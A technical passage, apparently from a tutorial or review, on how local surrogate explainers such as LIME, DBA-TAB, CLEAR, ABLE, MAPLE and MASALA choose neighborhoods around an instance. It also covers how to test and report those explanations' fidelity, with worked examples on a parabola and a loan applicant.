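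### Two boundaries at almost the same distance

Suppose a classifier changes its prediction when $x_1$ exceeds 1 or $x_2$ exceeds 1.01, and the instance is at the origin. The nearest boundary point is (1, 0). In a ball of radius 0.3 around that point, only $x_1$ affects the class, so Local Surrogate explains the prediction by $x_1$ alone. If the instance moves to (0, 0.02), the second boundary is 0.99 away and becomes the nearest, so the explanation uses $x_2$ alone.

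Sampling around the instance avoids this jump. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the two coefficients are 0.204 and 0.202 at the origin, and 0.203 and 0.206 after the move. Both surrogates correctly show that the features matter about equally.

Because Growing Spheres is random, Local Surrogate can give different explanations for the same instance. If the classifier has eight more features that it ignores, the search overshoots enough to make the two boundaries hard to tell apart. With the layers from the earlier calculation, about two in five runs would end at the second boundary.

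The choice of units also affects which feature Local Surrogate reports. The applicant who owes 27 thousand dollars is closer to the debt step when both distances are in dollars. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20 thousand dollars and debts have one of 14 thousand, the income step is 0.5 standard deviations away and the debt step is 0.64 away, so Local Surrogate would report income instead if distances were measured in standard deviations.

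Poyiadzi and colleagues object that the method gives no rule for the size of the ball, and that one boundary point may not be enough when the boundary surrounds the instance in several directions. An analyst can address the second problem by repeating the search, listing every boundary at a similar distance and explaining each one separately. For this applicant, "pay off 9 thousand or earn 10 thousand more" is a better answer than either option alone.

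### Distant boundaries and predictions without classes

When an instance is far from any decision boundary, a surrogate fitted nearby can match the model's class for every point in the neighborhood even if the surrogate's own boundary runs in the wrong direction. High local accuracy therefore doesn't show that the surrogate has found what separates the classes. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with an instance deep inside its class.

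Moving to the boundary solves that problem but leaves the instance's surroundings unexplained. White and d'Avila Garcez (2019) defend the move in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, arguing that a satisfactory explanation describes how the prediction would change if things had been different. The neighborhood must therefore extend from the instance to just past the boundary, however far away that is.

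This is a good argument for someone who wants a different decision, but a less convincing one for an insurer who sets prices from a predicted probability, because small changes in that probability matter even if the class stays the same. Vlassopoulos and colleagues counter that classifiers' probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and that a refused mortgage applicant may not care whether the estimated risk falls from 0.62 to 0.61. But the insurer's prices follow the probabilities whether or not they are accurate. An explanation of a boundary should at least report how far the instance is from it.

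A regression model, which predicts a number, has no decision boundary. Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) note in *MASALA* that Local Surrogate may not apply to such models. The analyst can create a boundary by choosing a threshold, but the explanation then depends on that threshold. For the parabola $f(x)=x^2$, a threshold of 9 moves the neighborhood from $x=2$ to $x=3$, where the slope is 6 instead of 4. Moving it makes sense if the threshold has a practical meaning, such as a price limit, but not if the analyst picks the threshold just to make the method work.

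### Boundary points where no data lie

A search in every direction can easily end at an unrealistic input. Suppose the instance is at the mean of both standardized features in the pair with a correlation of 0.9, and the class changes if $x_1-x_2$ exceeds 2 or if $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 2.83. In ordinary distance, the first boundary is 1.4 away and the second is 2.0 away, so Growing Spheres finds the first one. Only about one real record in 250,000 lies beyond the first boundary, compared with 7% beyond the second.

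Laugel and colleagues accept this in the 2017 paper because they want to describe the classifier even where it behaves absurdly. In a later thesis, Laugel (2020) treats it as a risk for all explanation approaches and proposes linking explanations to ground-truth knowledge so that they don't rest on artifacts of the classifier. The review *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) likewise describes surrogates as most reliable when the model is nearly linear in the neighborhood and the perturbations stay near the data manifold. Growing Spheres cannot keep the perturbations there because it doesn't use any data.

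Vlassopoulos and colleagues use real records to guide the search. Their method for tabular data, DBA-TAB (DBA stands for "decision boundary approximation"), works as follows.

1. It selects the training rows of the other class that are closest to the instance, 500 or 1,000 of them in the experiments.
2. It draws a line from the instance to each row and repeatedly halves the line to find where the black box's class changes.
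3. It takes the closest of these crossings as its center, $x_b$.
4. It creates two corner points for each feature by raising and lowering that feature of $x_b$ by an amount $\alpha$, which is proportional to the distance between $x_b$ and the instance.
5. It makes 500 samples as random weighted averages of all the corner points.
6. It queries the black box and fits a logistic regression, whose coefficients give the direction of the smallest change that would flip the class.

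Ten halvings locate a crossing to within a thousandth of the line's length, so 1,000 lines take about 10,000 queries, regardless of the number of features. The lines lead toward real rows, but they can still pass through unrealistic inputs if the data follow a curve. The method also assumes that the analyst has standardized the features and removed their correlations. In the example above, doing so puts the first boundary 4.5 standard deviations away and the second 1.45, which reverses the choice.

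Vlassopoulos and colleagues use corner points because they consider it hopeless to sample a ball densely when there are more than a few features. They are right, but fitting a linear surrogate doesn't require dense sampling, since a few samples per coefficient can be enough. Local Surrogate did well on the news data, which have dozens of features.

Averaging the corner points also makes the neighborhood much smaller than $\alpha$ suggests. With $d$ features, the typical distance between a sample and $x_b$ is

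$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{2d+1}},$$

which is about a fourteenth of $\alpha$ for 100 features. An analyst should report this distance and not $\alpha$.

To compare explanations, Vlassopoulos and colleagues moved each instance in the direction given by its surrogate's coefficients and measured how far it had to go before the class changed.

| Dataset | Distance, DBA-TAB | Distance, LIME | LIME's direction never reached the boundary |
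|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Breast cancer | 2.03 | 2.57 | 2.2% |
| Arrhythmia | 1.03 | 2.92 | 9.9% |
| Accent recognition | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0% |

DBA-TAB always reached the boundary, but it has an advantage in the test because it sets $\alpha$ by trying a range of values and keeping the one that makes this same distance shortest.

An experiment in which the true boundaries are known is more convincing. Vlassopoulos and colleagues described artificial flowers by five numbers and separated two classes with two flat boundaries. They measured how closely each explanation's direction matched that of the nearest boundary, with 1 for a perfect match. DBA-TAB scored 0.91 and LIME 0.67. When a match with either boundary counted, the scores were 0.998 and 0.77. DBA-TAB thus recovered one of the boundaries almost perfectly, but it wasn't always the nearest, partly because crossing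 the nearest one doesn't always change the class.

DBA-TAB and LIME can disagree about the direction of a feature's effect. For one patient in a heart-disease dataset, DBA-TAB gave the number of major blood vessels a large positive influence on predicted disease, while LIME gave it a large negative one. Vlassopoulos and colleagues attribute this to different goals, since DBA-TAB describes the decision boundary and LIME describes the probabilities around the patient. But LIME's sign may not hold even around the patient, because with the 11 features and the kernel they used, the effective neighborhood is centered only about a quarter of the way from the average patient to this one.

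For images, the method searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder and explains predictions using attributes that people have labeled. On celebrity photographs, it showed that a classifier for smiling women also reacted to blurriness and open mouths. A version of LIME that used the same attributes showed this too, and its directions reached the boundary at a distance of 2.1, only slightly farther than the method's 2.0.

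### From the instance to just past the boundary

White and d'Avila Garcez's method, CLEAR, covers the region between the instance and the boundary instead of choosing one end.

1. CLEAR changes each feature separately in regular steps, with the others fixed, until the class changes. It records the change needed.
2. It draws 50,000 samples across the whole input space and queries the black box.
3. It divides them into three bands by predicted probability and keeps the samples closest to the instance in each band, about 200 in total.
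4. It fits a regression that passes through the instance and may include squares and products of features.
5. It uses the regression to predict the change needed in each feature and compares the result with step 1.

For the first loan applicant, who owes 20 thousand dollars, step 1 finds both the 2 thousand dollar change in debt and the 10 thousand dollar change in income. Because it finds both, two boundaries at similar distances cause no sudden switch from one to the other. But changing one feature at a time misses boundaries that can be reached only by changing two features together, and it ignores correlations between features.

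White and d'Avila Garcez count a prediction from step 5 as correct if it is within 0.25 of the true change. The figures below are percentages of correct predictions.

| Dataset | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR with the boundary points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | 26 | 80 | 80 |
| Iris | 30 | 80 | 99.8 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 57 | 77 |
| Credit default | 12 | 39 | 55 |
| Breast cancer | 14 | 54 | 81 |

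The scores in the last column are too high because that version adds the boundary points from step 1 to the fit, with ten times the normal weight, and is then tested on the same points. The middle column is a fairer test of the neighborhood. CLEAR's squared and product terms account for some of its lead over LIME, but it stayed well ahead without them. Replacing the balanced sample with the nearest samples lowered its score, which supports extending the neighborhood to the boundary.

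CLEAR's test also exposes errors that the usual scores don't reveal. In one experiment on the Adult data, with a regression that didn't have to pass through the instance, the average adjusted $R^2$ was 0.97 and the regression reproduced 98% of the classes, but only 59% of its predicted changes were correct. An analyst who plans to tell someone how much to change should check the accuracy of the predicted changes directly, whatever method produced the surrogate.

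### Bracketing the boundary with adversarial attacks

ABLE (Khadka et al., November 2025) samples the model's decision boundary using adversarial attacks, which search for the smallest change to an input that flips a classifier's prediction.

1. ABLE creates 150 points within a distance of 0.2 of the instance.
2. From each point, it runs an attack to reach the other side of the boundary.
3. From there, it runs a second attack to return to the original class, which gives a pair of points close to the boundary on opposite sides.
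4. It fits a logistic regression to the 300 points.

Because the attacks start from many points, they can reach several boundaries. In the example with boundaries at 1 and 1.01, roughly half of the pairs would lie on each, so the surrogate would give weight to both features, whereas Local Surrogate would report only one.

Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on 18 neural networks, three for each of six datasets. The average $R^2$ was 0.91 for the best version of ABLE and 0.50 for LIME. However, they scored each method on samples from its own neighborhood, so the two averages measure fit over different regions. ABLE's test points all lie within 0.2 of the instance, while LIME's cover a much larger region.

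Three of the four versions, including the best, also use the network's gradients. The fourth needs only queries, so it is the only one that works on a true black box. It reached an $R^2$ of 0.83. Its top five features were about as stable under small changes to the instance as GLIME's, with an average overlap of 0.90 for both.

The boundary points may also be impossible inputs. Three of the six datasets contain only categories, such as a mushroom's odor, which Khadka and colleagues converted into numbers. An attack that changes these numbers gradually can end between two categories. In a table with many categorical columns, DBA-TAB can also land between categories as it searches along lines toward real rows. Changing one category at a time always gives a valid value.

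### Regions where the model behaves alike

A neighborhood can follow the model's behavior without being centered on a boundary, and this approach also works for regression. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) introduces MAPLE, which learns the neighborhood with a random forest.

The analyst trains this forest to predict the black box's outputs on the training rows. A row $x_i$ counts as close to the instance $x$ if the trees often put them in the same leaf. With $K$ trees, the weight is

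$$w(x_i,x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\mathbb{1}[x_i\text{ and }x\text{ share a leaf in tree }k]}{\text{number of training rows in that leaf}}.$$

MAPLE then fits a weighted linear regression to the real rows, using only the features that best separate the outputs at the tops of the trees. The neighborhood is narrow where the output changes quickly and wide where the output is flat. Features that the black box doesn't use have little effect on the neighborhood because the trees rarely split on them, whereas an ordinary distance counts every feature equally.

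Plumb and colleagues tested MAPLE on support vector regressions for eight datasets. They drew test points around each instance with a standard deviation of 0.1 and compared the surrogate's outputs with the black box's. MAPLE had a lower error than LIME on seven datasets, for example 0.21 against 0.37 on housing prices. With a standard deviation of 0.25, LIME was significantly better on the three datasets with the most features (70 to 103).

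The weakness is that trees split where the model's output jumps, so the neighborhood stops there. For the first loan applicant, the forest would split at a debt of $18,000 and an income of $50,000. Every row that shares the applicant's leaves would then have an output of 0.30, so both coefficients would be zero. In Vlassopoulos and colleagues' tests, MAPLE's direction never reached the boundary for 29% of the breast-cancer cases and 10% of the abalone cases.

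Plumb and colleagues suggest a way to detect such jumps. The analyst plots each feature's values among the rows with the largest weights and checks whether the instance is in the middle. The applicant's debt of 20 thousand would be near the lower end, because the lowest debt among those rows is 18 thousand. When the instance is off-center like this, a zero coefficient may hide a nearby jump.

MASALA also uses real rows, but looks for regions where the black box is roughly linear.

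1. For each feature, it compares the black box's predictions with the feature's values across the training rows and divides the range into stretches with a similar slope.
2. It selects the rows that fall in the same stretch as the instance for every feature.
3. It fits a linear regression to the black box's predictions for these rows.

MASALA chooses the number of stretches automatically, though the analyst still sets a distance for estimating the slopes. Requiring a match on every feature is a bigger problem because it can leave too few rows. One of Anwar and colleagues' datasets has 24 features and almost 46,000 rows of aircraft-engine data. If the features were independent and each had two equal stretches, far fewer than one row would match on all 24, on average. Engine measurements are correlated, so more rows will match, but the analyst should check how many.

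Looking at one feature at a time can also hide how features interact. Suppose the black box returns $x_1x_2$ and both features vary independently around zero. The average slope of the predictions against $x_1$ alone is zero everywhere, which gives MASALA no basis for dividing the range. Yet raising $x_1$ increases the output when $x_2$ is positive and decreases it when $x_2$ is negative.

Anwar and colleagues report that MASALA had an average error of 35.9 on the engine data, against 60.5 for the best competing method. On weather data, MASALA's error was 0.50, while LIME with a kernel width of 0.1 had an error of 0.00. They measured these errors only at the instance being explained, so the low errors don't show that either method's coefficients are right. Plumb and colleagues had shown that a surrogate can score perfectly at that point while explaining nothing. It only has to set every coefficient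 to zero and return the black box's prediction for that instance as its output for every input. MASALA does give identical explanations on repeated runs, because it has no random steps.

Other recent methods keep the neighborhood around the instance but use a surrogate whose slope can change within it. *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* introduces PL-LIME for cases where a feature's effect varies within the neighborhood, and HF-LIME uses hinge functions for the same purpose. For the parabola, such a surrogate could have one slope below the instance and another above it. It still can't describe a boundary that its samples don't reach, so for the applicant who owes 27 thousand dollars, the analyst would first have to widen the neighborhood or search for the boundary.

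## Testing and reporting a neighborhood

A surrogate can match the black box closely across its neighborhood and still describe the instance badly. An analyst who scores the surrogate only on samples from that neighborhood can't detect this, yet such scores are common. For example, *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) applies LIME to fault detection in energy systems and measures fidelity as the $R^2$ on each instance's neighborhood samples, averaged over the test cases.

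### One line, two scores

For the parabola $f(x)=x^2$ and the instance $x=2$, a kernel width of 0.75 gives an effective neighborhood centered at 1.28, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The line that best fits this neighborhood is $g(x)=2.56x-1.278$, with an $R^2$ of 0.90 there.

To test the same line near the instance, draw points $x=2+u$, where $u$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $s=0.1$. At these points $f=4+4u+u^2$ and $g=3.842+2.56u$, so the gap between them is $0.158+1.44u+u^2$. Its average square and the variance of $f$ are

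$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-g)^2\bigr] = 0.158^2 + (1.44^2 + 2\cdot 0.158)\,s^2 + 3s^4 \approx 0.049, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(f) = 16s^2+2s^4 \approx 0.160,$$

which gives

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{0.049}{0.160} \approx 0.69 .$$

More than half of the loss arises because the line is too low at the instance. Nearly all the rest arises because the line's slope is 2.56, while the gradient is 4.

A second line, fitted to samples around $x=2$ with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a slope of 4. Scoring both lines in both places gives:

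| | $R^2$ around 1.28 (standard deviation 0.6) | $R^2$ around 2 (standard deviation 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Line with slope 2.56 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Line with slope 4 | 0.33 | 0.999 |

Each line fits better than the other in the region where the analyst fitted it. If two papers each reported a score from their own neighborhood, 0.90 and 0.999, readers might credit the second method with a better fit, even though the scores come from different regions as well as different lines. A line fitted around $x=20$ would score even higher, with an $R^2$ of 0.99999, but its slope of 40 would be useless for explaining the prediction at $x=2$.

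The same problem affects published rankings. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, list $R^2$ scores for eleven LIME variants on eight datasets. They define fidelity on "the neighborhood data generated around the instance", which differs greatly between variants. DLIME uses a cluster of training rows, while GLIME samples around the instance. If each variant's score comes from its own samples, the table doesn't show which variant explains the instance best.

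### Six neighborhoods for one instance

In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi and colleagues plotted the neighborhoods that six methods produce for one instance. They used the half-moons data and a neural network as the black box. The methods were LIME, Local Surrogate, LORE and three others:

- LEAP estimates how many dimensions the data have near the instance and perturbs only within them.
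- PALEX replaces random subsets of the instance's values with values from the training data. Its weights depend on how often two rows appear together in frequent patterns.
- KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that fits a weighted regression, fixes some features at the instance's values and fills in the others.

The six plots look very different, although the instance and the black box are the same. The explanations can also conflict, as LIME's and KernelSHAP's did for one random forest prediction on the Adult census data. Poyiadzi and colleagues conclude that a practitioner has no way to choose between them, because researchers proposed solutions before defining the problem.

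No score can rank the six methods while the objective is unstated. Once someone states a purpose, it determines the test points, and the analyst can use the same points for every method. If a loan applicant asks what happens when income or debt changes by up to 5 thousand dollars, the test points come from the square within that range of the applicant's current values, regardless of where each method drew its own samples. The analyst must first turn each explanation into predictions for those points, which is easy for a linear formula or a tree. Shapley values divide up a single prediction and don't directly predict the output for a different income, so they need a different test.

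Sokol and Flach recommend measuring LIME's squared error in three places: around the instance, around the closest decision boundary, and on the whole dataset. It is best to report the three results separately. The error around the instance is suited to questions about small changes, while the error around the boundary is suited to questions about reversing the decision. The error on the whole dataset shows whether a supposedly local surrogate is really a global one.

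An analyst should also choose the tests before seeing the results. Knab and colleagues found that researchers who propose LIME variants often choose metrics that confirm the improvement they claim, and that many papers check only some of the relevant properties.

### Fidelity on held-out points

The most useful single test is to draw new points from the region relevant to the explanation's purpose, query the black box on them, and compare its outputs with the surrogate's. When Laugel and colleagues varied the radius of their test ball for three instances from the half-moons dataset, LIME scored much worse in small balls than in large ones, which a score at one large radius would not have shown.

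The parabola also shows why it helps to vary the size of the test region. For bell curves centered on $x=2$, the line with slope 2.56 has an $R^2$ of 0.22 at a standard deviation of 0.05, 0.69 at 0.1, 0.82 at 0.3 and 0.70 at 1, and it never gets much above 0.82. The line with slope 4 stays above 0.9 until the standard deviation reaches about 0.76. The second line fits better at all of these sizes, so the first is not a broader description of the same instance.

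In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi and colleagues use the term coverage for the size of the region a surrogate describes. They recommend exploring a range of sizes, and they value high coverage because it shows users how far an explanation generalizes. Favoring high coverage makes sense if the analyst first sets a minimum fidelity. Otherwise, a global surrogate would always be preferred because it covers the largest region.

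When the purpose requires realistic inputs, the analyst can use real records as test points. *ExplainReduce* (2025) applies each local model to the nearest neighbors of its instance in the data and averages the loss. The paper calls this average "instability", but it measures fidelity on nearby real records. In a sparse region the nearest records may be far away, so the analyst should also report their distance.

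Even a held-out $R^2$ is a weak check on coefficients. If the analyst raised the line with slope 2.56 to the right height, its $R^2$ around $x=2$ would be 0.87, although its slope would still be 36% too small. For a nearly linear black box with one feature, a relative error $r$ in the slope lowers $R^2$ by only about $r^2$. With many features, a coefficient can even have the wrong sign and barely lower $R^2$ if its feature contributes little to the variation in the output.

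Absolute errors are hard to interpret without a baseline. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* tests each surrogate on 50,000 fresh samples. For a neural network on breast cancer data, it reports that LIME has a root mean squared error of 0.985 at the default width. The outputs are probabilities, so always predicting 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 0.5. The error also depends on the size of the test region. For a naive Bayes classifier on liver data, LIME's error is 0.449 at width 0.3 and 0.023 at width 4, so a study that reported only one of these widths could make LIME look terrible or excellent.

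High fidelity also doesn't show that the black box's predictions are correct. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to regression neural networks. Some surrogates matched the network closely but lost its accuracy advantage over a simpler model, and in several cases they predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. This can happen because the network's advantage may come from a small part of the variation in its predictions, which a surrogate can miss and still have high fidelity. Eshbaugh tested surrogates for whole networks, but a local surrogate can have the same gap between fidelity and accuracy.

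### Features known in advance

Fidelity scores compare outputs, but users usually want to know which features matter. An analyst can check an explanation's features directly by testing the method on a transparent model, where the features used are known. Gaudel and colleagues measure recall, the share of the model's features that the explanation finds, and precision, the share of the explanation's features that the model uses.

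s-LIME's perfect scores for logistic regression did not carry over to decision trees. On the Compas data, its explanations of a tree had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.25, so on average three quarters of the features they listed were ones the tree didn't use. LIME's figures were 0.65 and 0.33. On the diabetes data both methods did much better, with recall near 0.95 and precision near 0.80.

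Simulations with known slopes test the sizes of coefficients, which lists of features don't. Kopper's simulations showed that a wide kernel can reverse a coefficient's sign. Neither kind of test proves that the same settings will work on a rougher black box. The reference answer can also favor one method, as when researchers define the correct attribution by the formula that their preferred method computes.

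An analyst can also plant a known effect in the actual black box by adding a known function of one feature to every recorded output, then refitting. If the analyst adds a straight line with slope 1 to the parabola's outputs, the coefficient rises by only 0.4 at width 0.1 with LIME's ridge penalty, which shows that the penalty is shrinking it. Detecting a neighborhood with the wrong center requires a planted curve, because a line has the same slope everywhere. Adding another $x^2$ should raise the coefficient by 4 at the instance, but at width 0.75 it rises by 2.56. The test needs no new queries, but it can't show whether the black box has features of its own that the samples miss.

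### Changing the width and the sampler

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, identify three sources of uncertainty in LIME: random sampling, how close the samples are to the instance, and differences between instances. They found all three even for black-box models with high test accuracy. Repeating a run with a new random seed measures only the uncertainty from random sampling.

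A plot of the coefficients against the width shows how much the explanation depends on the width. The analyst can also change the sampler, for example from independent noise to nearby real rows, while keeping the spread about the same. If the explanation changes little in these tests, the exact settings matter little. If it changes a lot, it may still be correct within its own range, as with debt and income in the loan model.

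Stability across widths isn't proof of accuracy either, because all very wide kernels give nearly the same global surrogate.

Checking whether the samples are realistic matters when the question concerns plausible cases. One way is to train a classifier to tell the samples from real rows. Such checks use only the inputs, so they can't show whether the surrogate matches the black box. Real records far from the instance being explained would also pass most of them. An auditor who deliberately breaks the correlation between two columns should expect the samples to fail these checks and can say so in the report.

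### Repeated runs

The energy study repeats each explanation ten times with new samples. If $w^k$ is the list of coefficients from run $k$ and $\bar w$ is the average list, its stability score is

$$1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\lVert w^k-\bar w\rVert}{\lVert\bar w\rVert},$$

with $K=10$. The study reports very consistent explanations for fault detection.

This score can favor the wrong neighborhood. On the bumpy version of the parabola, without a penalty, it would be about 0.99 at width 0.75 and 0.93 at width 0.1. The slope is more stable at width 0.75, but it averages 2.56 there, compared with 3.96 at width 0.1, and the underlying curve has a gradient of 4.

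Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use the average cosine similarity between runs, which depends mostly on the largest coefficients. Suppose one run returns (1, 0.1, −0.05) and the next returns (1, −0.05, 0.1). The second and third coefficients have changed sign, but the similarity is 0.98. In their tests, the deterministic DLIME scored 1.000 on all eight datasets, while its fidelity ranged from 0.26 to 0.76. Their own method, which uses a smoothed decision tree as the surrogate, scored 0.82 on images of digits. They suggest that some variation may help users find a more faithful explanation. It might if users compare several runs on held-out points, but someone who sees a single run can't tell whether it is one of the more faithful ones.

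Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also measure regularity, the similarity between an instance's explanation and those of its nearest neighbors. This similarity declined most slowly for ordinary LIME as they included more distant neighbors. They attribute this to the linear surrogate's rigidity, which makes its explanations nearly the same everywhere.

Repeated runs are most useful for deciding whether to draw more samples. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) finds that, on images, more queries to the black box make LIME's explanations more consistent and more faithful. If the main coefficients still change sign between runs after the analyst quadruples the number of samples, the settings probably need to change.

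### A benchmark on 32 tables

In May 2026, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* compared LIME with Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average. The black boxes were logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees, trained on datasets with 4 to 1,776 features. For each dataset, the researchers chose up to five rows per class that all three models classified correctly and up to five that all three got wrong. LIME used 200 Gaussian samples and a kernel width of 0.1.

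The main faithfulness test replaces features with a baseline and checks whether the change in output follows the attributions. The researchers grouped the results by the accuracy of the black box. For correctly classified rows, the group averages ranged from −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME, 0.28 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP, and 0.81 to 0.94 for feature ablation, on a scale where 1 is best. But LIME was the most robust of the three. Small changes to the input changed its explanations by 0.12 to 0.45 on average, compared with 0.99 to 1.40 for Kernel SHAP.

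The study concludes that LIME isn't reliable with these kernel settings, and the settings probably explain much of the result. If the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 1 on the normalized features, a kernel width of 0.1 reduces 200 samples to an effective sample size of about one, even with four features. A ridge penalty then pulls the coefficients toward zero. Coefficients near zero barely respond to a small change in the input, so the same fault could produce both the low faithfulness and the high robustness.

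The faithfulness test also suits some explainers better than others. Feature ablation does almost exactly what the test does, as the researchers point out. A LIME coefficient fitted to Gaussian samples is a slope, while the test measures the effect of moving a feature to its average. Two features can have equal slopes but very different effects if one is far from its average and the other is close, so even a perfect estimate of the gradient would not get a perfect score.

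A second faithfulness test, which removes features in order of importance, hardly distinguished the methods. For correctly classified rows, their averages were within about 0.04 of one another in every group. In the robustness figures, LIME's average sensitivity is higher than its maximum sensitivity in three of the ten groups, which is impossible if both come from the same perturbations. The benchmark is good evidence that a narrow kernel with 200 samples is a bad default for tables, but much weaker evidence about LIME with a well-chosen neighborhood.

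### What to report

*Context-Adaptive Inference*, a July 2026 review, advises analysts to define the neighborhood in which an explanation is valid. It notes that the sampling scheme, the kernel width and the flexibility of the surrogate determine what analysts can learn about the black box. Its checklist covers the data and the neighborhood, the surrogate and its penalty, measures of faithfulness and robustness, sensitivity to settings and random seeds, computing limits, and known failures. It also recommends reporting the share of test cases with an acceptable local fit, which is helpful when explaining many predictions.

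The checklist includes a local $R^2$ but doesn't require a separate test set, so an analyst could complete it with a score computed on the samples used to fit the surrogate. It also omits the effective sample size. The template below adds both. It describes an explanation for the applicant who earns 40 thousand dollars, owes 20 thousand and has an approval probability of 0.30.

| Item | Entry for the loan applicant |
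|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out how the approval probability responds if income or debt changes by up to 5 thousand dollars |
| Surrogate | Decision tree with one split |
| Sampler | Uniform, with income and debt drawn independently because the applicant can change one without the other |
| Center | The applicant |
| Distance | Measured separately for each feature, in dollars |
| Width | 5 thousand dollars either way, with no kernel |
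| Number of samples | 5,000, of which about 1,500 fall below the debt step |
| Effective sample size | 5,000, because all weights are equal |
| Held-out fidelity | $R^2$ of 1.00 on 5,000 new points from the same square (0.63 for a linear surrogate) |
| Repeated runs | Ten runs place the split within a few dollars of 18 thousand |
| Limits | Income also matters once it rises by 10 thousand dollars |

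Here the test points can come from the same square as the fitting samples, because the purpose defines that square. They must still be new, since a large tree could memorize the old ones.

The analyst needs to tell the applicant only two things. Reducing the debt to 18 thousand dollars would raise the approval probability from 0.30 to 0.55, which is enough for the loan. A raise of up to 5 thousand dollars would make no difference. Before sending this advice, the analyst should query the bank's model at a debt of exactly 18 thousand dollars, and withhold the advice if the predicted probability is still too low for approval.

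### When to withhold an explanation

The quickest check is to compare the surrogate with the black box at the instance itself. The loan surrogate from the 20-thousand square fails this check because it predicts approval for an applicant the bank refused, so it should not be given to anyone as an explanation, regardless of its $R^2$.

A held-out $R^2$ of zero or less is another clear reason to stop. If the score is positive but low, the analyst can first try a more flexible surrogate on the same samples. For a neural network trained on California house prices, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos report an $R^2$ of 0.30 with a linear surrogate, 0.89 with a decision tree and 0.96 with their smoothed tree. If the scores are similar on new points, the linear surrogate scored low because it was too simple, and the neighborhood was fine.

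Coefficients are also not ready to report if the effective sample size is smaller than the number of coefficients, or if the largest ones change sign between runs. More samples may solve either problem. Coefficients that are all zero are worth reporting if the model returned the same output for thousands of usable samples, but not if nearly all the weight was on one sample.

An analyst who withholds the surrogate can still tell the applicant what the black box returns for a few specific changes, such as a debt of 18 thousand dollars or an income of 50 thousand. Those outputs come directly from the model, so they don't depend on the choice of neighborhood.
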